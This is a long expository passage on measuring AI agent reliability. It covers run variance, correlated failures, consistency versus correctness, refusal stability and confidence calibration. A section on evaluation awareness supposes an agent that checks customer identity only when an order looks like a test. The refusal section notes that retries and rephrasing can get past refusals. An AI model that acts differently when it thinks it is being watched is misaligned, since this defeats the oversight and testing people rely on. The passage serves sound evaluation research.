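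Real agents' behavior is partly repeatable and partly random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, combined three models with two scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools, and two randomness settings. They ran each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks, making 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can change a token and everything after it. In one pair of runs at that setting, the agent produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. In one run it searched a single file and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

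The same data show how strongly outcomes cluster by task. One agent succeeded on 63.5% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 10%, but the measured figure was 49.1%. The 63.5% average largely reflects a mixture of tasks that the agent nearly always solves and tasks that it seldom solves.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is

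(B + W/N) / M

B is the variance in true success rate across tasks. W is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance from chance in a single attempt at a task with true success rate p. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding attempts per task reduces only W/N.

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.073. Treating each attempt as a separate task gave 0.025, about a third as much. An evaluator who can run 400 attempts and wants to know about future requests would do better to try 400 different tasks once each.

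Repeated attempts are still useful for comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks. With the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points, and 36 runs to detect 1 point. Repetition also gives some evidence about each task, but five successes in five attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every attempt succeeds, even though the true success rate may be below 100%.

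### Components that fail together

If long tests are impractical, an operator may try to reach a low failure rate by combining moderately reliable parts. Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent requests, and the shop adds a second model that reviews each approval and also misses 1% of frauds. Only 0.01% of frauds get past both if their mistakes are independent, but the rate stays at 1% if both miss the same forged receipts.

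Butler and Finelli examined this idea for flight software, where separate teams write several versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If three versions each fail once per million inputs and their failures are independent, the system fails about three times per trillion inputs. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

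An operator can't easily check independence for very reliable parts either. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, joint failures might still occur once in 10 million hours, far more often than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli note that a century of testing would most likely reveal none. The independence assumption is weaker still for AI systems in which one copy of a model checks another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents using the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong answer.

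### How bad the harm is

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a harm occurs, not on how large it is. Suppose a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so the refund agent loses £10 on one request in 100, £100 on one in 1,000, and so on up to £1,000,000 on one in 10 million. Each of the six sizes adds 10p to the average loss per request, so the true average is 60p.

A test of 3,000 requests has about a 72% chance of containing no loss of £1,000 or more. In a test with no loss that large, the average loss would be about 20p, a third of the true figure. The rule of three would correctly put the rate of such large losses below 0.1%, but it would place no upper limit on their size. In live operation, the shop should expect a £100,000 loss about once a month and a £1,000,000 loss about once in ten months.

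Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but common enough to dominate the average. The average from a short record is then usually too low, and it jumps when a large loss occurs. Pan and colleagues want benchmarks to report the tails and the severity of failures instead of averages. An operator could set a tolerable rate r for each class of harm and require 3/r trials without a harm of that class. The most severe class would have the lowest tolerable rate and need the longest record, so a test of any fixed length gives the weakest evidence about the most severe harms.

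### New versions and new users

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it, in the conditions in which it ran. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of operating systems differs greatly from one site to another. They state that there was no method for using a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another. The shop's record from established customers may not predict what happens when the shop opens to a new country, or when thieves learn that an agent now decides refunds. Thieves also choose their requests in response to what the agent does, so future requests are not random draws from the same population as past ones.

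Replacing the model raises the same problem even if the customers stay the same. Pan and colleagues treat evidence of reliability as expiring when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change, and they recommend retesting whatever the change affects. A higher average success rate is not enough to show that the old record still applies. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training, its average success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its measured rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls may be due to chance, but others could be new faults in cases the old record covered.

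If the shop needs 3 million clean requests to support its claim of less than one harmful payment a month, it must operate for three months. If its supplier changes the model every month, the count never passes one million unless the shop has some reason to think that each version is no more dangerous than the last. That reason would be a prior belief, and the shop can't get it from the old version's operating record.

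## Experiments on whether consistent behaviour is correct and safe

The consistency rate is the easiest of the three numbers in the shop's monthly report to measure before launch, because the shop needs only repeated runs, not a record of real harms or an answer key. But the rate is evidence of safety only if consistent behaviour is usually correct and consistent errors are usually harmless. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested the first condition much more thoroughly than the second.

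### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of consistency in agents. They used the 26 customer-service tasks and GAIA, whose 165 tasks require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. They tested 15 models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

After running each task five times under ordinary conditions, the team reworded the instructions, injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls with a probability of 0.2, and altered the names and formats that the tools used. For each kind of change, the robustness score is the success rate under the change divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. The ratio compares averages, so an agent that starts failing some tasks after rewording but starts passing an equal number of others would still score 1.

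Most models scored near the maximum when tools failed or changed format. Rewording the instructions lowered scores more, and much more for some models than for others. Rabanser and colleagues find this odd, since a failed tool is a real obstacle, while a reworded instruction still means the same thing.

They also combined consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score) into one reliability score. This score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while success rates rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. Consistency was among the parts that improved least. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because having more ways to solve the same task makes their behaviour vary more. Calibration improved noticeably in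 recent models. Discrimination improved on customer service but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models.

A language model measured safety by checking the customer-service transcripts for violations of four rules. The agent had to avoid unauthorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get round the policy. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but consistency changed little over the same period, so the consistency scores alone would not have shown this improvement.

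Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average hides rare disasters. They calculate the safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of the worst kind in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those violations would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, which a tiny gain in consistency would offset. The separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99.

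The study has several limitations, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. The team used only two sets of tasks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and ran each with only one scaffold. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement, and the choice of metrics was partly subjective. Agents may also be less consistent in use than in the study, because the team set randomness to zero where it could and an operator may need a higher setting to get the best success rate.

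Mistakes in the tasks can also distort such measurements. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the 26 customer-service tasks with the original 50, they found that removing the faulty tasks made the agents look much better calibrated, because an agent appears overconfident when a wrong answer key marks its correct solution as a failure. Consistency did not reliably improve, as one would expect, since an agent that fails a task every time is scored as fully consistent whether the agent or the answer key is at fault.

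Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would not need a separate measure of consistency, because it would always succeed, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report results for an agent built on GPT-5 on OSWorld, a set of tasks performed on a desktop computer. In ten runs of each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%.

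Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for the causes of the variation. Removing randomness from the sampling of three smaller models raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Rewriting the tasks to state what counted as success helped more reliably, raising pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the inconsistency in test results may therefore come from vague requests. If a customer writes "sort out my order" and the refund agent sometimes sends a replacement and sometimes pays a refund, making it always do the same thing would raise its consistency rate without showing which the customer wanted.

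### How often a repeated answer is wrong

Exam questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to compare consistency directly with correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected for a course assignment. The students tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. They asked a model each question 50 times. For each set of 50 answers, Ding compared the level of agreement with whether the most common answer was right.

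The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of comparison group, model or prompt, and question set. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Asking a model to reason step by step made it more accurate but improved this correlation only slightly.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was the most consistent, but its consistency was the weakest evidence that its answers were correct. On GPQA, it reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. It was wrong in 52% of all cases, so accepting only the high-agreement answers would have reduced the error rate by just four percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, but only 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 48% of all its answers.

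The experiment behind these percentages had several limitations. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Ding did not study models trained to reason before they answer. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record exactly which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated part of the experiment on 48 questions and recorded the model versions. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the mini model and was no more accurate, although the sample was too small to confirm the difference in correlation. A few of the questions may also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

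Ding then asked three newer Claude models the same 48 questions, ten times each. Opus 4.7, the most advanced of them, reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. For Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. This suggests that the pattern extends beyond one company and older models. The evidence is weaker than that from the main experiment because Ding used few samples and could not control the models' randomness or switch off their internal reasoning.

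Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions had little to do with their content. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same for only 35% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. For the larger model, the content stayed the same for 56%. Both models chose option D less often than chance, whatever it contained. The accuracy figures are imprecise because there were only 48 questions, but an operator can repeat the test easily and cheaply. If the refund agent picks from a menu of actions, the shop could reorder the menu and see whether the decisions stay the same.

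In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it is asked, which they call self-consistent errors. They generated one answer to each question with randomness off and 15 more with it on, and counted an error as self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same as the first. They tested models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which repeating the question cannot reveal, therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

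The team also tested how well several methods separate errors from correct answers. A method that measures disagreement among samples had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that vary, but between 0.36 and 0.54, roughly chance or worse, on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because samples agree completely on every self-consistent error but not on every correct answer. A score based on agreement can therefore easily rate these errors as more reliable than correct answers. The other methods also got worse, including classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity, which is more surprising. Adding the internal activity of a second model as it read the answer improved detection.

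### Why wrong answers repeat

A model can repeat an answer just because it is more likely to produce that answer than any other. Suppose it answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 70%. A single answer has a 30% chance of being correct, but the majority answer from 51 attempts has a chance of less than 1%. With more attempts, the majority answer becomes more consistent and even less likely to be correct.

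Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to estimate how much of the agreement such preferences explain. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from all but one of the runs, simulated independent answers with those preferences, and compared the simulation with the remaining run. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. It reproduced practically all of it in five other models that the team ran under a single procedure. The analysis does not show where the preferences come from, though shared misconceptions in the training data are one possible source.

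Reasoning before answering appears to make a model's errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, that let a user switch reasoning on or off. Comparing each model with itself removes differences in size and training. The study also included four other models and covered 74,944 answers in total, with five sets of questions and eight answers to each question.

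Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical:

C = Σ m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question, m is the number of times a particular wrong answer occurs, and the sum is over the different wrong answers. If a model gives five wrong answers and four of them are the same, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. With reasoning on, the average C rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of questions), typically by about 0.13. For the smaller model on GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The rise was almost as large when Althoubi used only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without, so it is not only because the errors that remain with reasoning are on harder questions.

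Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. On mathematics problems like those used to tune the methods, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and a majority vote corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors in either mode. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers with higher confidence scores. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was significantly better than a plain vote.

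The controlled comparison covers only one family of models and only exam questions. If the result holds for agents, a shop that switches to a reasoning model should expect fewer wrong refunds, but repeated runs would be less likely to expose the ones that remain.

### Agreement between models

An operator might try to avoid these blind spots by asking several models, such as three that each judge whether a refund follows the policy, since separate models may have learned different misconceptions. Tan and colleagues found some support for this, as a larger Llama model repeated only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors.

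*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Although the title refers to using models as judges, the models in this experiment answered finance questions themselves. The team took 200 questions from each of four sets, including professional exams for financial analysts, and changed them in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, reordering the options, adding irrelevant text and translating the question into Spanish, French or German. Each kind of change produced three variants. The team calculated a consistency score by comparing the answers to the variants and the original, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as high.

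Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had high consistency. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The share of errors with high consistency ranged from 48% on the easier analyst exam to 83% on a set of calculations from financial tables. A stricter threshold made little difference, because most of the consistent errors had complete or nearly complete agreement. The same question could be counted once for each kind of change, so the 1,213 cases represent a smaller number of separate mistakes.

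The two models also shared many of these errors. Among the 4,264 cases that both models answered, both were consistently wrong in 159, compared with about 45 expected if their failures were independent. Some of that excess would arise even between unrelated models, because some questions are harder than others. Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with the Claude models partly avoids this problem by considering only questions that both models in each pair got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of those questions, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from the models' general preferences for particular options. Each comparison included only 12 to 15 questions, and the excess was not statistically significant for Opus 4.7.

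The low figure from Tan and colleagues does not contradict the other two. They counted how often a second model repeated an error with complete consistency, and they included cases where the second model answered correctly. Ding left those cases out. Also, when two models both get a four-option question wrong, they have only three wrong answers to choose from, so they can match by chance. The figure from Tan and colleagues gives the shop a reason to add a second judge, but the shop should not treat the judges' mistakes as independent, given the other two figures.

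### What agreement is useful for

Consistency can still be useful evidence of correctness, and in the finance results the two were strongly related. The rates below are calculated from the published figures. About 6% of the high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. A filter that kept only the high-consistency answers would have kept 90% of all answers and reduced the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. Most of the errors would still have been among the answers it kept, because it would have kept far more answers than it removed.

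| Models and questions | Share of answers with high agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova) | 90% | 6% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA (Ding) | 62% | 36% | about two thirds |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA (Ding) | 77% | 48% | about two thirds |

In every row, low agreement is a useful warning. Whether high agreement is reassuring depends on how often the model is right and why its answers agree, which the consistency rate does not show. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small sample with known answers before trusting a consistency filter in a new field, and publishing the error rate among the answers it accepts.

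Althoubi's results are more favourable to agreement than Ding's. In the two Qwen3 models, agreement separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.81 to 0.96. An operator with limited staff could rank answers by agreement to decide which ones a person should check first.

Agreement can also save computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops asking a question once one answer has a clear majority. The rule needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50 and had the same error rate of 60%, so the answers were still not trustworthy.

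Repeatable behaviour makes failures easier to investigate. If the refund agent takes the same steps each time it receives the same request, an engineer can reproduce a wrongful payment, find the step that caused it and confirm that a fix works. An auditor who examines one transcript also learns something about the others. Rabanser and colleagues give this reason for measuring the order of an agent's actions as well as the result, but they add that repeatability may be undesirable in creative work. Repeatability helps an auditor even if the agent behaves badly, because the bad behaviour is easier to find and describe.

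### Consistency of harmful answers

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 language models answered 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options might lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and calculated a stability score, which is 100% when every answer is the same.

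When given only the question, the models chose a high-risk wrong answer in 12.0% of cases. Their average stability was 87.8% on those answers and 94.9% on correct ones. In 8.0% of all cases, the models gave a high-risk wrong answer with a stability of at least 80%, so about two thirds of these errors would have passed a filter with that threshold.

Giving the models a short explanation, written by a clinician to support the correct answer, reduced high-risk errors to 2.6%, but about three fifths of the remaining errors were highly stable. Hospitals could not supply such explanations in practice, because writing them requires already knowing the answer. In a more realistic test, the models could consult a radiology reference site. Replacing a single search with a process of several searches and reasoning steps raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but it also raised the rate of stable harmful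 errors from 5.7% to 8.0% of cases. An operator who monitored only accuracy and consistency would have chosen the longer process.

Majority voting over a model's repeated answers changed the average results by no more than one percentage point. When Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. Serious errors also clustered on particular questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option, so adding more models to a vote would do little for a patient whose case resembled one of them.

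A second radiologist, who did not see the first labels, repeated the labelling as a check. The study is useful here mainly because it separates harmful errors from harmless ones, which few studies of consistency do. It found no sign that harmful answers vary enough for repeating a question to catch most of them. The questions were text with fixed options, so the study does not measure what happens to patients when doctors use such systems.

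### Whether refusals repeat

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. Evaluators often test this by sending each harmful request once. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) under 20 settings that combined four levels of randomness with five random seeds. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

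Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests did not get the same label for all 20 responses. Even with randomness at zero, 5% to 12% of requests had more than one label, and at the highest level 13% to 24% did. The labelling accounts for part of this, because some borderline responses probably changed label although the model had behaved in much the same way. Larsen compared two judges' labels for two of the models and found that the judges agreed on 89.1% of responses. For one of these models, 32% of requests had mixed labels according to one judge and 27% according to the other.

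Most of the variation came from requests that people might also disagree about. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and examined one model closely. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, whereas the few requests about self-harm almost always had the same label. These results do not show that the models give out instructions for serious violence on every fifth attempt.

Ranking models by consistency can put a less cautious one first. Gemma 3 was the most consistent of the four models but refused the least, 78.5% of the time, and complied fully in about 7% of responses. Qwen 3 was among the least consistent but refused 92.5% of the time and complied fully in about 1% of responses. Within each model, however, the requests refused most often also received the most consistent responses. Four models are too few to establish that more consistent models are generally less cautious.

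Larsen measures consistency as the share of a request's 20 responses that have the most common label, and counts requests below 80% as unstable. This describes typical behaviour reasonably well, but people who want harmful instructions can try again. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time and complies the other 5%. Its consistency is 95%, well above the threshold, but someone who sends the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful response. An evaluator can easily miss the problem, because Larsen recommends up to ten samples to find a request's usual label, and ten samples would contain no harmful response about 60% of the time. For safety, the chance of at least one failure in as many attempts as an attacker could make is a more useful figure.

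Larsen kept the words of each request fixed, but a person who has been refused is more likely to rephrase the request, translate it, or approach the subject gradually over a long conversation. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an ordinary task made some agents fail. This is a reason to test refusals in the same way, though it does not show how often rewording would overcome a refusal. Averages are again the wrong summary, because a refund agent that refuses a fraudulent claim in nine phrasings out of ten is 90% consistent but will still pay a thief who uses the tenth. A useful test would report the worst result for each claim across phrasings, languages and lengths of conversation, and how hard the evaluator searched for it.

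### From the test to real use

A consistency rate depends on the test conditions, including the randomness setting. For the Llama model in Larsen's experiment, the share of requests with mixed labels rose from 5.1% with randomness at zero to 23.6% at the highest level. If an operator tests at zero for tidier results and then launches at a higher setting for more natural replies, the measured rate does not apply to the launched system.

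Small changes to the input can also affect results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screens their agents saw, without altering the tasks' requirements, and pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. When Wind and colleagues added a single distracting sentence to the clinicians' explanations, the rate of high-risk errors rose from 2.6% to 3.5%. Real customers send the refund agent old screenshots, forwarded emails and irrelevant complaints, so a test that leaves these out is likely to overstate how consistently the agent behaves.

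Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, creates a more serious problem. Suppose the shop's test orders all have round prices, made-up customer names and past delivery dates. During training, the agent earned a high score for checking identity on orders like these. It may have learned to check identity whenever an order looks like a test, and to skip the check on real orders, where skipping it makes customers happier. Its behaviour would then be consistent across tests and consistent across real conversations, so both consistency rates could be 100%. This could happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, as long as training rewarded different behaviour in two situations the agent can tell apart.

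Repeating the test more times only adds evidence about orders that look like tests. If the agent checks identity in all 1,000 test runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for such orders, but no bound for other orders. Varying the wording has the same limitation if the variants keep the features that let the agent recognise a test.

To look for the difference directly, the shop could copy real requests into the test, replace the personal details, and compare how often the agent checks identity in the copies and in the originals. It could also have a person check a random sample of live conversations against the rules. A gap between the rates for the copies and the originals would be evidence that the test does not represent real use, though it would not show whether the agent had recognised the test or was reacting to some other difference. Rabanser, Larsen,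 Wind and their colleagues did not make this comparison in their experiments, so even their best consistency figures describe behaviour under test.

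## Experiments on whether confidence predicts success

An evaluator can test a confidence score by comparing it with the actual outcome. In 2026, researchers did this for models answering exam-style questions and for agents on long tasks. The best models' scores were fairly informative on the questions, but agents' scores were often little better than chance at separating successes from failures.

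### Question answering

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have met them in training. There were 50 spatial puzzles, 50 precise calculations, 50 questions about exact words in well-known texts, and 50 about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave the probability that its answer was right.

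Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude first on the unrounded figures. Because Gemini was right more often, they conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The difference in Brier scores disappears on rounding, so it is weak evidence for this conclusion. It is more informative to compare each model with a constant forecast that gives the model's own accuracy as the confidence for every answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies.

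| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its constant forecast by 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28%, so Opus 4.6's scores added more. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that did worse than 0.1875, but its scores still carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were nearly all either close to 25% or above 80%, and an operator would have done better to ignore them and assume 55% every time.

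The test's human baseline is a single volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question, so it is very weak evidence about people in general. The questions are short and in English, and outsiders can't inspect them. The published error margins cover variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having only 200 questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, although many models refused because a question asked for copyrighted text, not because they were unsure. Developers have since released newer models, so none of these scores should be taken as current.

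Question difficulty also affects whether a model looks overconfident. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and published their analysis plan in advance. On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

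Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by giving each model a person's sex and minimum age and asking it to predict the age at death. The model also had to state the chance that its prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the true chance, so the result does not depend on an answer key that might be wrong. For the 1-year range, the models reported a 34.2% chance on average, when the true chance was 9.6%.

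Models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated on this task. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of success was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 2 points in the reasoning models and 7 points in the others. The simplest explanation, which Michael and colleagues take from research on people, is that confidence is a noisy signal and changes less than accuracy does. If the shop checks its agent's calibration on ordinary refunds, it should therefore expect the scores to be too high on difficult disputes, where it most needs them.

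### Agents that assess their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. One agent wrote a patch, and hidden tests determined whether it worked. A second agent, built on the same model, then read the patch and the surrounding code and estimated the chance of success, but could not run anything.

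| Model | Patches that worked | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models are clearly overconfident. With only 100 tasks, it is less certain how well their confidence scores separate successes from failures. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its scores may be no better than chance or may be modestly useful.

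Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents for an estimate before any work had begun. These estimates ranked the tasks slightly better than those made with more information, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. None of the differences was statistically significant, but all three favored the earlier estimates. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts agents from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the first estimate was a 45% chance of success, on the grounds that the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

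Estimates made partway through an attempt were no more helpful. Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by nearly the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Between those points the average must have matched the true success rate of 27%, but even then the estimates would have been no better at showing which attempts were going wrong.

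Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, lowered average confidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT's confidence fell almost as much for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points). Gemini and Claude lowered their scores more on the bad patches, as a reviewer should, but the sample was again too small to rule out chance.

### Rescaling scores

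When a system is overconfident by a predictable amount, an operator can correct its scores afterwards. Platt scaling is a common method. The operator takes past scores with known outcomes, fits an S-shaped curve to them, and uses the curve to convert each new score:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

Here s is the old score, and a and b are the values that make the curve fit best. Kaddour and colleagues applied this method to GPT's assessments of finished patches. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the instruction to look for bugs had reduced it only to 0.30.

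The conversion removes most of the calibration error but leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged, because the curve rises from left to right (as long as a is positive). AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it stays at 0.58. If the original scores had contained no information, the best-fitting curve would have been flat and given every patch 35%, which is calibrated but no more useful for finding failures than the refund agent's constant 95%.

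The correction is still worth making, because an operator who reads 73% might let the agent work alone, while one who reads 35% is unlikely to. But it only helps operators decide whether to trust the agent in general. A shop that wants to send doubtful refunds to a clerk needs scores that discriminate between likely successes and likely failures. Correcting the scores with a rising curve can't improve this discrimination, because it keeps them in the same order.

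The Brier scores support the same conclusion. Forecasting 35% for every GPT patch would give a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the unscaled confidence scores and 0.31 for those from the search for bugs. For all three models, every method that Kaddour and colleagues tried, including combinations of early and late estimates, scored worse than always forecasting the model's success rate.

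Software is also a favourable case, because tests show clearly whether a task succeeded. The models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may well do better. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent agents but that discrimination had not improved on every set of tasks, so a lower ECE alone would not show that the problem had gone away.

### Scores that only measure the length of a run

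Some agents report confidence at every step, and the operator has to combine these scores into one for the whole run. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared several ways to combine them with GPT-5.1, using 100 tasks in each of three simulated settings. On household chores described in text, multiplying the step scores gave an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, depending on the prompt. Taken alone, this result would be some of the best evidence that an agent can predict its own failures.

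Matsnev then replaced the agent's scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94. Scoring each run as 1 divided by its number of steps raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. Multiplying many numbers below 1 gives a small result, so long runs received low scores whatever the agent had reported. Long runs were also the ones that failed, presumably because an agent that cannot find the mug keeps looking until it runs out of steps.

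The control was less damaging in the other two settings. On a simulated shopping site, the real confidence scores reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.88, and length alone reached 0.74 to 0.84. The small difference might be due to confidence. On copies of real websites, neither predicted success well. Length is a good warning sign for someone reviewing finished runs, but it is fully known only once a run is over, and by then the refund agent has made the payment. A reader who sees a high AUROC for an agent's confidence should compare it with the AUROC for the number of steps alone.

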